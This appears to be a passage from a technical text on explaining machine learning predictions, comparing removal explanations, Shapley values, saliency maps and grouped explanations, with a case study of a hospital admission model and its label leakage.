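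Saline has a positive Shapley value but is missing from the first removal explanation. The Shapley value measures how much saline raised the output compared with an empty record, while the removal explanation lists the drugs that the prediction of admission depended on.

The two answers can be much further apart. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, give the example of a system that acts if the score

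A + B + 10AC + 10BC

is at least 1. When all three features are present, the score is 22 and the Shapley values are 6 for A, 6 for B and 10 for C. But C has no influence on the decision. It adds to the score only if A or B is present, and either of those is already enough for the system to act. The only removal explanation is A and B.

One remedy is to calculate Shapley values for the decision itself, coded as 1 or 0. A and B then get 0.5 each and C gets 0. But Fernández-Loría and colleagues show that a system that acts only if A and B are both present has the same three values. Removing either feature changes that system's decision, whereas changing the original system's decision requires removing both. For the toy patient, the values for the decision are 2/3 for the antibiotic and 1/6 each for the diuretic and saline. The equal values for the diuretic and saline fit the two removal explanations,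 but the three values don't show that deleting the antibiotic alone would leave the prediction unchanged.

### Editing the record and watching the score

Prospector, an earlier tool by Krause and others, shows how the score for one patient would change if a single feature took a different value. For the toy patient, the score falls to 0.574 without the antibiotic, 0.818 without the diuretic and 0.858 without saline. No single change alters the prediction.

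To explain a prediction with several changes, Prospector approximates their joint effect by treating the features as independent and combining the effects of single changes. Adding the separate drops for the antibiotic and saline appears to leave the score above 0.5, but the actual score without both drugs is 0.450.

Google's What-If Tool also lets users edit a case and rerun the model. It can find the nearest counterfactual, the most similar case in the data that gets a different prediction. For the toy patient, that case must differ in at least two drugs, and might be a patient who received only saline. Because the counterfactual is a real patient, the comparison doesn't rely on an artificial record, but the two patients may also differ in drugs that didn't affect the prediction.

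A change that would alter a prediction is more useful to know about if the person can make it. Fernández-Loría and colleagues describe a man who receives a warning that he is at high risk of a heart attack. The system might not have warned a woman with otherwise identical data, but he can't act on that. Their method lets users assign a penalty to each change, so that the search prefers several changes in daily habits to one impossible change.

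Now suppose that the hospital sent the toy patient home, so that the score of 0.909 was a confident error.

| Method | Question | Result for the toy patient |
|---|---|---|
| Removal explanation | Which drugs did the prediction depend on? | antibiotic and diuretic, or antibiotic and saline |
| Shapley values | How much did each drug raise the log-odds above those of an empty record? | 2, 0.8 and 0.5 |
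| Editing one drug | What would the model predict for a slightly different patient? | still admission, with the lowest score when the antibiotic is missing |

All three methods point to the antibiotic as the first thing to check. Somebody may have recorded it by mistake, or this patient may have had a single dose before going home, whereas most others had a long course. The error may also be due to chance, since about 9% of patients with this score go home even if the scores are calibrated. Whether a prediction is an error also depends on the true label, which none of these methods uses, so they explain only the prediction.

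For a missed admission, editing is the most useful of the three because a developer can add a drug or another feature to the record and see what would have raised the score above the threshold.

### Baselines, correlated drugs and impossible patients

To calculate what a drug contributed, a method has to compare the patient with a baseline that represents not having that information, such as an empty record or the average patient. Suppose that 20% of patients receive the antibiotic, 10% the diuretic and 80% saline. Measured against the average patient, the Shapley values are 1.6, 0.72 and 0.1. Saline's value is close to zero because most patients get it. A patient who did not get saline would have a value of −0.4 for it, so even an absent drug can have an attribution.

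Fernández-Loría and colleagues argue that the baseline should depend on who is asking. A bank manager may be satisfied to learn that the bank refused a loan because the applicant's income was below average. The applicant would learn more from a comparison with similar applicants who got loans.

Correlated features cause a deeper problem. If patients receive the antibiotic and saline together or not at all, a second model with coefficients of 1.25 for each of these two drugs would give every real patient the same score as the first, because the two coefficients still add up to 2.5. But its Shapley values for the toy patient are 1.25, 0.8 and 1.25, and its only removal explanation is the antibiotic and saline, which no longer includes the diuretic. Each explanation is faithful to its own model, and we cannot tell from data on such patients which model is better.

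*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that this problem has no general solution. When features are collinear, meaning that they carry the same information, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable across equally good models and complete, meaning that it orders every pair of features. In the toy example, a third model, with 0.5 for the antibiotic and 2 for saline, also gives every real patient the same score as the first. A faithful ranking puts the antibiotic ahead of saline for the first model and behind it for the third. A stable and complete ranking must choose one order for both models, so it is unfaithful to one of them. The proof assumes only that such rival models exist, and a computer has checked it in the proof language Lean.

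Correlation also makes deletion questionable. If the two drugs are always given together, deleting the antibiotic but keeping the saline creates a record that matches no real patient. The model still produces a score for this record, but it wasn't trained on any like it, so the score may not be sensible.

### The impossibility theorems and the replies to them

People often read a positive attribution as a sign that increasing the feature would raise the score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this inference fails for a large class of methods. The methods concerned have two properties:

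- Completeness: the attributions add up to the difference between the output for the case and the average output for the baseline.
- Linearity: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then a feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, a method for models whose output has a slope with respect to each feature. Its attribution for feature j is

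(x_j − x′_j) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_j (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

The method averages the slope for feature j along a straight line from the baseline x′ to the case x, then multiplies that average by the change in feature j from x′ to x.

Suppose two models use dose as their only feature, and both give a score of 0.2 at 0 mg and 0.8 at 10 mg. In one model, the score rises all the way, while in the other it peaks at 8 mg and is falling at 10 mg. Completeness requires the attribution to equal the difference in score, which is 0.6 for both models, so the attribution doesn't indicate whether a higher dose would raise or lower the score. If a model's score is the same at 0 and 10 mg, the attribution is 0, even if the score changes steeply around 10 mg.

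Under two assumptions, the general theorem shows that a user who sees only the attributions can't do better than random guessing at telling apart two kinds of local behaviour, such as rising and falling. The first assumption is that the feature can vary over an interval around the case and part of the baseline lies outside that interval. The second is that the possible models include functions made of straight pieces that behave in any desired way near the case and bend elsewhere, a condition that ordinary neural networks meet.

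"Random guessing" here refers to the worst case over all possible models, and the methods may do better on the models that training produces. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also examined average performance, using polynomial models in theory and eight standard datasets in experiments, and found that the methods could still fail.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to medication records, because a yes/no feature can't vary over an interval. For such a feature, the obvious question is what the model would predict without the drug, which can be checked by running it once. For other features, Bilodeau and colleagues similarly recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model many times. For very small changes, the slope at the case itself is reliable.

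One response to the failure of separate attributions is to give attributions to groups of features instead. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) contrasts the theorem with its own impossibility result, which needs only very simple functions and one group of correlated features. It then proves a positive result for grouped attributions. In the toy example, the antibiotic and saline would get a joint value of 2.5 in all three models, which removes the disagreement but doesn't separate the two drugs.

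Another response is to question the required properties. In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) consider complete and linear methods that also give zero to features with no effect. They prove that for a smooth model, the attribution from any such method equals the slope times the distance from the baseline, plus a remainder. Under a further continuity condition, the remainder is small if the model is nearly linear. The toy model is exactly linear in its log-odds, so all of these methods return 2, 0.8 and 0.5.

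Taimeskhanov and Garreau consider completeness too restrictive and drop it. They start from functions that equal 1 inside a box and 0 outside it, define attributions for these functions, and combine them to cover more complicated models. In one version, a feature's attribution is the average output when that feature keeps its value and the others vary uniformly from 0 to 1. For the toy patient's log-odds, this gives 1.65, 1.05 and 0.9. The drugs rank in the same order as before, but saline's attribution is now more than half the antibiotic's, compared with a quarter for the Shapley values. Dropping completeness avoids the theorem's conditions, but it doesn't settle which of these numbers a developer should use.

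### Testing fidelity

A removal explanation passes one test of fidelity by definition, because deleting its features must change the prediction. Attributions have to be tested separately, usually also by deleting features. Sufficiency is the drop in the score when only the features with the highest attributions are kept. Keeping only the antibiotic lowers the toy patient's score from 0.909 to 0.731, a drop of 0.18. A small drop is better, because it means the kept features are nearly enough to produce the prediction. Sensitivity is the drop when those features are removed instead, which is about 0.33 here.

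These tests use the same kind of artificial records as the explanations they assess, so a model's odd behaviour on such records can distort both. Taimeskhanov and Garreau cite an alternative test, in which researchers randomised parts of the model or data. Some methods for explaining image predictions still produced much the same result, so those methods can't be describing what the model learned.

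*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) examines how a model's predictions change when part of the input is removed. Software can't remove part of an image, so it typically covers that part with black. In one of the paper's examples, a classifier correctly found a tumour in a brain scan, but predicted "healthy" when other areas were blacked out, although the tumour was still visible. LIME or SHAP could then report the background as evidence of a tumour, because covering it lowered the tumour score.

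Missingness bias is a systematic shift of this kind towards particular classes. Sridhar and colleagues measure it as

Σ q_c × ln(q_c / p_c),

where p_c is the share of original inputs that the model assigns to class c, and q_c is the share of altered inputs. If the model finds tumours in half of the original scans but in only 20% of the altered ones, the bias is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19. It is 0 if the shares stay the same.

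Their correction, MCal, adjusts the model's output without changing the model. It replaces the raw outputs z for an altered input, one number per class, with Wz + b. The matrix W and the vector b are fitted so that the corrected prediction for an altered input matches the model's prediction for the original. With four classes, W and b contain only 20 numbers in total. The fitting problem is convex, so fitting can't get stuck in a solution that is only locally best. Because the bias depends on how much of the input is missing, the researchers recommend a separate correction for each level of deletion.

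They tested MCal on eight medical datasets of images, exam questions and tables. It often reduced the bias more than retraining the model on altered inputs or modifying its architecture. Part of this advantage comes from correcting each level separately, since a single correction for all levels typically did worse than retraining. On the brain scans, MCal also improved the sufficiency of LIME and SHAP explanations without reducing the model's accuracy.

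The improvement in sufficiency is weaker evidence of fidelity than it seems. MCal's target is the original prediction even when the black areas cover the tumour, and because it has access only to the outputs, it can't distinguish a scan with missing background from one with a missing tumour. It therefore tends to pull predictions for altered inputs back towards the original ones, which also improves the sufficiency score. In addition, the explanations describe the corrected model, so they may not fit the original model if that is the one in use.

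Medication records could have a similar bias. If patients with short drug lists mostly go home, a model may lower the score whenever a drug is deleted, even one with no particular connection to admission.

### Maps that highlight whatever stands out

For images, attributions are usually maps that highlight important pixels. In a well-known example, the map for a classifier of horses and cars highlighted a photographer's watermark that appeared more often with one class than the other. Researchers concluded that the method had exposed a shortcut. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such a map would look different if the watermark were useless for the task.

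The researchers collected 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs and made three versions of the dataset. In the first, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark, which made it a potential shortcut. In the second, half of each class had the watermark, so it carried no information about the class. The third had no watermarks. They trained neural networks on each version and tested them on all three. The table shows the AUC.

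| Watermark in training | Tested with informative watermark | Tested with uninformative watermark | Tested without watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Uninformative | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| None | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The networks in the first row had clearly learned the shortcut, because they did much worse once the watermark stopped predicting the class. The networks in the second row did equally well on all three tests.

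Clark and colleagues then applied five attribution methods: Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP, Deconvolution and two variants of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which traces a network's output back through its layers. For each test image with and without the watermark, they divided the average importance of the pixels in the watermark's area by the average over the whole image. The ratio was about 2 with the watermark and about 1 without it, whichever version the network had learned from.

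Across all the networks, the presence of a watermark in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this ratio, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been informative or uninformative in training explained only 2% to 3%. Networks trained without watermarks gave the watermark more importance than the others did. A simple edge-detection filter, which uses no network, produced similar maps.

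The researchers also repeated the experiment with the colours encoded in reverse, so that bright pixels had low values. The images contained the same information, and the networks classified them about as well. But for Gradient SHAP and one variant of LRP, the watermark now lowered the importance of its area, as it did for Integrated Gradients on the networks trained with watermarks. This may be because Integrated Gradients multiplies by the distance from the baseline, which is often an input of all zeros, so pixels with low values get low attributions almost automatically. Deconvolution and the other variant of LRP still gave the watermark more importance.

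A second study varied the brightness of 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles. Again, all the methods except Deconvolution gave more importance to brightness in brighter images, whether or not brightness had predicted the class in training.

Some of these results are compatible with high fidelity, because a model can use a feature that carries no information about the class. Suppose one measurement is the sum of a useful signal and some noise, and a second measurement contains only that same noise. The best model subtracts the second from the first, even though the second is unrelated to the label. Likewise, a network may process a watermark in order to remove its effect. Clark and colleagues also took absolute values, so their maps don't distinguish pixels that raised a score from pixels that lowered it.

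Even so, a developer who saw the watermark highlighted would probably suspect a shortcut in all three kinds of network, although only one kind uses it. The AUC table shows which one by comparing performance on images with and without the watermark. The experiments covered only convolutional networks (a common type for images) and default settings. They did not include LIME or removal explanations, so the results don't carry over to medication records.

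### Tracing an error back to training images

Sometimes the cause of an error is in the training images rather than the misclassified image. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) trained a network to distinguish sheep from cows after adding a red square to the corner of training images with sheep. The network learned to rely on the square and often classified sheep without one as cows. Grad-CAM, a common method for mapping which parts of an image influenced a prediction, mostly highlighted the sheep in a misclassified image and couldn't highlight the missing square.

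Training feature attribution looks for the cause in the training images instead. It first measures how similarly a training image and the test image would change the network's parameters:

S = cos(∇L_test, ∇L_train),

where each ∇L is the list of slopes of the loss with respect to the parameters. If S is positive, a further training step on the training image should lower the loss on the test image, and if S is negative, it should raise it. The method then calculates how S would change with each pixel of the training image, which produces a map. For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training images were sheep with the red square, and the maps highlighted the square.

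In another example, a network classified a sheep as a dog. The two training images that contributed most to the error were a dalmatian that looked similar to the sheep and a photograph of a dog with a sheep. The map highlighted the dog in the second image. A developer could check the labels of images that show both animals or add more training images of similar sheep.

To test the maps, Bacha and George took 1,000 pairs of images, kept only the most influential pixels of one image in each pair and trained the network on it for one more step. With 10% of the pixels, the loss on the other image fell by 0.156 on average, compared with 0.083 for a random 10%. The advantage was statistically significant when they kept up to 60% of the pixels. This supports using the maps as a guide to the effect of further training. But the network had not trained on these images before the test, so the results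 don't measure how much its original training depended on those pixels.

Like the watermark, the red square stands out in any image, so the maps might highlight it even if the network doesn't rely on it. Bacha and George found that the square received more importance as they added it to more of the training images and the network relied on it more. That is encouraging, but a stricter control would add the square equally often to images of sheep and cows, so that it didn't help tell them apart. If the maps still highlighted it, they would be responding to its appearance and not to a shortcut. A later section covers a related approach, showing clinicians similar cases from the training data.

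### Explanations that a model writes in words

A language model that can process images can explain its answers in sentences. *ExCritique* (Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque, 2026) presents a visual tool for checking thousands of such explanations. The model in the study first answers a multiple-choice question about an image and then writes an explanation for that answer. Because the explanation is written afterwards, it may not describe how the model arrived at the answer.

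ExCritique plots the distributions of three automatic scores, each from 0 to 1:

- Visual fidelity: a second model turns the claims in the explanation into questions about the image, and the score is the share that a checking model answers with yes.
- Contrastiveness: the software masks the answer options in the text, estimates how strongly the rest supports each option and divides the estimate for the chosen answer by the sum for all of them.
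- Concept attribution: the score is the share of relevant things in the image that the explanation mentions.

Users can select ranges of these scores, open single cases and see how each score came about.

None of the three scores measures how faithfully an explanation reflects the model's computation. Visual fidelity compares the explanation's text with the image. The scores can also be high when the answer is wrong. In one case, the model was asked which of two solutions had a higher concentration of green particles. It wrongly answered that they were equal, yet its explanation scored 1.00 for contrastiveness and 0.75 for visual fidelity.

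Another question was about the relationship between a cow and a sheep. The recorded answer was competition, but the model chose symbiosis. Its explanation got full marks for concept attribution just for mentioning both animals. The estimated support was 0.915 for symbiosis and 0.995 for competition, which gave a contrastiveness of 0.479. This score correctly indicated that the text supported both answers. A contrastiveness of 0.001 on a question about the colour of a shirt was much less informative, because masking the colours had removed most of the evidence from the text.

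Sixteen people with experience in machine learning spent ten minutes with ExCritique and ten with a spreadsheet-like display of the same information. They flagged an average of 2.44 possible problems when using ExCritique and 1.69 when using the spreadsheet, although they did not open significantly more cases. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.04 to 1.47, so the true advantage could be very small. Hossain and colleagues counted what participants considered a problem without checking whether those judgments were right.

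## Grouping explanations to diagnose a hospital admission model

An explanation of one missed admission doesn't show whether the patient was an exception or the model has a wider problem. If the model is wrong about 80 of 200 patients who share an explanation, a developer has much stronger evidence of a wider problem. Krause and colleagues therefore computed a removal explanation (the drugs whose deletion changes the prediction) for every held-out patient in the admission data, then grouped patients with identical explanations.

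### Three linked views

The first view contains the mirrored histogram of scores, a confusion matrix and an ROC curve. Clicking on a bar of the histogram opens the second view, the Explanation Explorer, for the patients with those scores. It lists one explanation per row, with four pieces of information:

- the names of up to three drugs, with a marker if there are more
- a bar showing how many patients the model predicted would be admitted or sent home, with hatching for wrong predictions
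- the number of patients, divided by true label
- an odds ratio, which compares admissions in this group with admissions among the other patients.

Users can sort the rows, search for a drug or hide small groups. From any row they can open the third view, the Item Level Inspector, which shows patients' records as rows and drugs as columns. Identical records with the same prediction and outcome share a row. The grid can put the drugs that best separate the outcomes first, so a user can see whether the wrongly predicted patients received a drug that the others didn't.

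The three-drug model from the previous section shows how the grouping works.

| Explanation | Drugs in the record | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| antibiotic | antibiotic, alone or with one other drug | admitted |
| antibiotic, diuretic | all three | admitted |
| diuretic | diuretic and saline | admitted |
| diuretic | diuretic only | sent home |
| saline | saline only | sent home |
| (empty) | none | sent home |

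The diuretic appears as the explanation for two opposite predictions. For a patient who also received saline, the model predicts admission, and deleting the diuretic changes the prediction to "sent home". For a patient who received only the diuretic, the model predicts "sent home" whatever the algorithm deletes, so the explanation is the whole record, which contains only the diuretic. The Explanation Explorer merges these patients into one row.

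The rows also depend on which explanation the algorithm finds first, because a patient with all three drugs could equally well be grouped under "antibiotic, saline".

### The odds ratio of a group

The odds ratio for a group is

OR = (P_e / N_e) / (P_t / N_t),

where P_e and N_e are the numbers admitted and sent home in the group, and P_t and N_t are the numbers among all the other patients. (Krause and colleagues describe the comparison in words as being with the full set, but their definitions use the remaining patients.) The 95% confidence interval is

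exp(ln(OR) ± 1.96 × √(1/P_e + 1/N_e + 1/P_t + 1/N_t)).

The tool draws the odds ratio in red if the interval includes 1, which means the group's admission rate could be the same as everyone else's. The hospital admitted about 1,292 (27%) of the 4,784 held-out patients in the first dataset. The table shows results for four invented groups of these patients.

| Group | Admitted | Sent home | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
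|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 60 | 1.83 | 1.22 to 2.74 |
| B | 8 | 12 | 1.81 | 0.74 to 4.43 |
| C | 50 | 50 | 2.77 | 1.86 to 4.12 |
| D | 26 | 74 | 0.95 | 0.60 to 1.49 |

Groups A and B have the same admission rate, but B is so small that its rate could be due to chance. In their examples, Krause and colleagues hid explanations shared by 20 patients or fewer.

Group C shows that a high odds ratio doesn't mean the model predicts well. Its patients are much more likely than others to be admitted, so the odds ratio is high, but if the model predicts admission for all of them, it is wrong for about half. The tool can also sort rows by "uncertainty", which puts odds ratios closest to 1 at the top, so Group C would be far down the list.

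Group D shows the opposite problem. Suppose the model predicts admission for 20 of these patients, 18 of them correctly, and predicts "sent home" for the other 80, 72 of them correctly. It is correct 90% of the time, but the group's odds ratio is close to 1 because the two subgroups' odds ratios offset each other. Calculated separately, they would be about 25 and 0.30.

Krause and colleagues acknowledge that merging opposite predictions distorts the odds ratio. They did so to help users notice such cases, and they consider their results unaffected because the predictions for both outcomes were correct about equally often. Group D shows that equal accuracy doesn't prevent the distortion, since both kinds of prediction are 90% correct there. The hatching is a better guide to errors than the odds ratio, and splitting each row by predicted outcome would avoid the distortion.

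### Saline and contrast medium

The team trained four kinds of model on the first dataset of 5,980 patients. Logistic regression and a random forest both reached a test AUC of 0.79, a neural network reached 0.80, and naive Bayes reached 0.52, barely better than chance. The team examined the neural network.

The most common explanation was sodium chloride, the saline given through a drip. Many of the predictions in this group were wrong, and the odds ratio was not significantly different from 1. The Item Level Inspector showed that the model predicted admission when patients had received saline with other drugs and "sent home" when they had received only saline. Doctors use saline to hydrate patients and to deliver other drugs, so it probably reveals little about how ill a patient is. The many wrong predictions suggest that saline was a weak signal, though the merged odds ratio alone could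 not establish this.

Other groups made more medical sense. Vancomycin, an antibiotic for serious infections, and furosemide, a drug for heart failure, were linked to admission. Ibuprofen was linked to going home, probably because many patients with pain had nothing serious. Saline combined with painkillers or anti-nausea drugs was also strongly linked to going home.

Two groups of patients had admission rates close to the overall rate. One had received ipratropium and albuterol, which treat asthma and chronic lung disease, and the other had received saline, ondansetron (for nausea) and morphine. The model predicted "sent home" for both groups, so it must have been wrong about the roughly 27% who were admitted. The third view showed that these patients had received no other drugs, so the records within each group were identical, and no model using these features could separate the patients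 who were admitted from those who weren't.

Diatrizoate meglumine is a contrast medium that patients receive before certain scans, so its presence in the record shows that a doctor ordered a scan, but not what the scan found. Predictions for this group were often wrong, and the odds ratio was close to 1. The other drugs in the grid separated the outcomes to some extent, but Krause and colleagues warn that a rule built on that separation would overfit the held-out patients.

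### Half the patients had no medication recorded

The obvious missing information was the diagnosis, so the team collected a second, larger dataset that included it. This dataset had 154,580 patients, and the hospital admitted 20% of them. The team used 30,916 patients for training and held out the other 123,664. To compare the two datasets, they began with models that used only medications. The table shows the test AUC.

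| Data | Logistic regression | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| First dataset, medications | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Second dataset, medications | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Second dataset, medications and diagnoses | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.88 |

The fall from 0.80 to 0.68 was unexpected. In the histogram, many patients had exactly the same score. The Explanation Explorer showed that this was because 62,776 patients, about half of those held out, had no medication recorded. The next largest group, with ibuprofen as its explanation, had only 2,011 patients.

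Because these 62,776 patients had identical records, the model had to give them all the same score. It predicted that all of them would be sent home, but the hospital had admitted 11,394. About 24% of all possible pairs of one admitted patient and one sent home are within this group. The model can't rank one patient in such a pair above the other, and AUC counts each tie as half a success.

The paper doesn't give the odds ratio for this group, but it can be estimated. If exactly 20% of the 123,664 patients were admitted, the group's admission rate was 18.2%, compared with 21.9% for everyone else, which gives an odds ratio of 0.79 (95% interval 0.77 to 0.81). Because the published 20% is rounded, the odds ratio could be anywhere from 0.75 to 0.84.

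Chance is therefore very unlikely to explain the difference, even though the difference is less than four percentage points. If the group had only 100 patients with the same admission rate, the interval would run from about 0.47 to 1.30, and the tool would draw it in red. An odds ratio can be significant merely because a group is large. This group was important because of its size and its 11,394 wrong predictions.

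Krause and colleagues suspected that the hospital's system had failed to record some medications. The first dataset had not included patients with no recorded medications, and leaving them out of the second brought the best test AUC back to 0.80. That explains the drop, but a hospital using the model would still have a problem, because every patient arrives with an empty medication record and the model has no data to predict from until a doctor orders something.

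### When the diagnosis gives away the outcome

Adding diagnoses raised the neural network's AUC from 0.68 to 0.88. Almost all the explanations now consisted of diagnoses, such as sepsis or small bowel obstruction. Only a few strongly predictive drugs, including ibuprofen and vancomycin, still appeared, and the contrast medium no longer did.

The improvement was of little use, because doctors make the final diagnosis at about the time they decide whether to admit the patient. A prediction that needs the diagnosis comes too late to get a bed ready. This is a form of label leakage, which *Label leakage unmasked* defines as occurring when the features contain information that derives from the outcome or is a consequence of it.

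The largest explanation in the new model, the diagnosis "Unspecified", was an even clearer leak. It covered 2,619 patients. Until a change of policy, doctors had been allowed to leave out the diagnosis if they admitted the patient, so a missing diagnosis was evidence of admission. The hospital had admitted 2,105 of these patients, which gives an odds ratio of about 18. Krause and colleagues could not explain why it hadn't admitted the rest. They split the patients at random, so the training and test data would both contain patients from before the change, and learning the old rule would improve the model's test score. Testing on later patients would be more likely to expose the leak.

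Leaks of this kind are common in published work. In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) used MIMIC-IV, a public database of patient records from a Boston hospital, to train models that predict death in hospital from diagnosis codes alone. The models got AUCs of about 0.97. But in this database, staff assign the codes after the patient has left the hospital or died, and the most influential codes included cardiac arrest and brain death. Of 92 published studies that used MIMIC data to predict something during a hospital stay, 37 included such codes, even though the timing is in the database's documentation.

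Inspecting the features helps only if somebody knows when and why the information was recorded. Brain death is an obvious leak in a model that predicts death. The leak is harder to see with a scratched cornea, which was the 17th most important code in one of the models. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that doctors record such minor problems mainly when a patient is stable. In the admission model, the Explanation Explorer showed that diagnoses had replaced drugs, but users had to know how the emergency department works to recognise the leak.

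Krause and colleagues conclude that the model without diagnoses, though statistically weaker, was more useful in practice. They are right that a model with an AUC of 0.88 is of little use if its predictions come only when the doctor decides. They also argue that experts who know the weaker model's strengths could accept its clear predictions and wait for the doctor in ambiguous cases. They did not test this, or measure how much earlier the hospital could have prepared beds. They also suggest using diagnoses only for ambiguous patients, but this would not have saved time for those patients either.

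Medication orders may also leak the outcome. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* points out that any information generated after the intended time of prediction can reveal the outcome, such as the start of antibiotics for sepsis. A doctor who orders vancomycin may already expect to admit the patient. The model's prediction would then depend partly on the doctor's decision, but it would still be useful if the order comes well before a request for a bed. Krause and colleagues call medication the earliest recorded sign of the outcome, but they don't report results restricted to orders placed by a particular time. *A framework for understanding label leakage in machine learning for health care* (2023) recommends judging each feature by how the predictions will be used, including when and how often the model makes them.

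One way to reduce the problem is to predict from what staff record on arrival. *A Global and Local SHAP-Driven Interpretable Framework for Early Hospital Admission Prediction* reports that early logistic regression models using vital signs, demographics or administrative data reached AUCs of 0.69 to 0.85. Those figures come from different hospitals, but they suggest that 0.80 from medications is unexceptional. Krause and colleagues argue that adding age, gender or mode of arrival might raise accuracy but would not resolve the ambiguous groups. That seems too pessimistic, at least for the patients with lung disease, since age and vital signs might well separate some who received the same two drugs. In *Explainable Machine Learning for Predicting Hospital Admission at Emergency Department Triage*, Dave, Robert and colleagues (2026) aim to predict admission at the end of triage, the first assessment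 of a patient's urgency, and criticise earlier studies for neglecting calibration and explainability.

### Does grouping help people find problems?

The case study shows that the workflow can help people find real problems in the data. It doesn't show how well others would do with it, because the doctor and the machine learning expert who used it co-wrote the paper and had spent a year helping to develop the workflow. The study also had no comparison group. A count of empty records would have revealed the 62,776 patients without medication, and before anyone trained a model, someone familiar with the department might have objected to using final diagnoses.

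Krause, Perer and Bertini (2018), in *A User Study on the Effect of Aggregating Explanations*, ran a more direct test, which they describe as work in progress. They gave 100 participants two models that predict whether a house has a high or low price. One was more accurate on its data (88% compared with 82%), but those data contained a bias that made larger houses seem cheaper. The participants were split into four equal groups. Two groups saw individual cases in a table, one with explanations and one without. The other two saw histograms of many cases, also with or without explanations.

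Participants who saw grouped explanations detected the bias significantly more often than those who saw single-case explanations. But single-case explanations may have made people worse at the task than the plain table did, so part of the advantage of grouping could come from comparing it with a weak baseline. The significant differences had p-values between 0.03 and 0.05, which is weak evidence given several comparisons and only 25 people per condition. A quarter of the participants who noticed the bias still didn't change their minds about which model to trust. Some said they trusted the accuracy figure more than their own judgment.

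### Grouping by one feature or by similar attributions

Grouping identical explanations works well when they are short. If most patients had explanations containing ten drugs, hardly any two would match, and the Explanation Explorer would become a list of individual patients. Krause and colleagues note that this may happen with overfitted or very complex models.

*Interpreting Black-Box Classifiers Using Instance-Level Visual Explanations* (Tamagnini, Krause and colleagues, 2017) presents Rivelo, a tool that starts from single features instead. Rivelo lists the features that appear most often in removal explanations, and when the user selects one, it shows every explanation that contains that feature. In the three-drug model, selecting the antibiotic would group the first two rows of the table. Rivelo then shows the cases, marks the errors and gives access to the original data.

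In the main example, a random forest classifies Yelp reviews of doctors as positive or negative, with an AUC of 0.875. One of the words most often used to explain positive predictions was "Dr.", which has no obvious connection with praise. After reading some of the reviews, the researchers concluded that satisfied patients tend to name the doctor ("Dr." and a surname), while dissatisfied ones write "the doctor". Counting both forms across all the reviews would have been a simple test of this conclusion. Many of the wrong predictions based on "great" came from sarcasm or from "not great", which the model couldn't recognise because its features recorded only which words were present. Reading the raw text therefore led to a specific suggestion for improving the model, which was to add features that represent negation.

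Rivelo discards explanations longer than five words, which left about 23% of the test reviews without one. These reviews may not be typical, because reversing a prediction usually takes more deletions when its score is far from the threshold. Confident errors could therefore be among the predictions most likely to go unexplained. Tamagnini and colleagues did not run a user study.

Attributions are harder to group because two cases almost never have exactly the same numbers. *SUBPLEX*, by Chan, Yuan and colleagues (2020), treats each case's attributions as a point in a space with one dimension per feature. It first uses principal component analysis to combine the dimensions into a few that preserve most of the variation. K-means clustering then divides the points into k groups, each centered on the average of its points. The user chooses k, examines the average attributions in each group and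 can redraw the groups by hand.

Chan and colleagues tested the tool on a neural network that accepts or rejects credit applications, using 6,600 applicants with 37 features. With k = 5, one cluster had no large attributions. An expert removed it and found distinct patterns in the remaining cases, such as reliance on recent credit enquiries or on the age of the applicant's accounts. A developer looking for poorly predicted cases should probably start with the removed cases, even though leaving them out makes the other patterns clearer. In another test, the expert added meaningless random features to the data. The network relied on them most for applicants without a clear pattern, which suggests that its decisions about these applicants were less reliable.

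Low attributions can also have a harmless cause. The expert replaced the most influential features with random numbers and retrained the network. Two thirds of the applicants were then in a cluster with no large attributions, which the expert took to mean that the network made inconsistent decisions about them. But if the attributions measure differences from an average applicant, they will also be small for anyone with a fairly average score. Checking the true labels within the cluster would help decide between these explanations.

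The map of the clusters needs similar caution. SUBPLEX projects the points onto a flat surface using a method that pulls points in the same cluster closer together. The gaps between clusters are therefore partly a product of the clustering and aren't independent evidence for it. Five data scientists tried the tool in one-hour interviews. Most were sceptical of the map, and some asked where its axes were. Chan and colleagues did not measure whether users reached correct conclusions.

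### Averaging over parts of images and ranges of values

Images present another difficulty, because the same pixel may show an eye in one photograph and grass in the next. Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, combine attributions by what the pixels depict. A segmentation model finds named parts of each image, such as "mane" or "hooves". For each part, the software calculates the mean attribution of its pixels,

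a_i = (1/Z_i) × Σ M_i(x, y) × A(x, y),

where A(x, y) is the attribution of the pixel at position (x, y), M_i(x, y) is 1 if that pixel belongs to part i and 0 otherwise, and Z_i is the number of pixels in the part. If attributions can be negative, the software takes the absolute value of this mean. The results form a Segment Attribution Table for the image, and the tables of many images can be averaged in two ways. Relative aggregation averages only over images in which the part was found, while absolute aggregation counts it as 0 in all the others.

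The choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose eyes appear in all 100 images with a mean attribution of 0.02, and a watermark appears in 20 of them with a mean of 0.05.

| Part | Images | Relative average | Absolute average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes | 100 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Watermark | 20 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Relative aggregation is therefore better for finding rare shortcuts, and absolute aggregation for describing what matters across the whole dataset.

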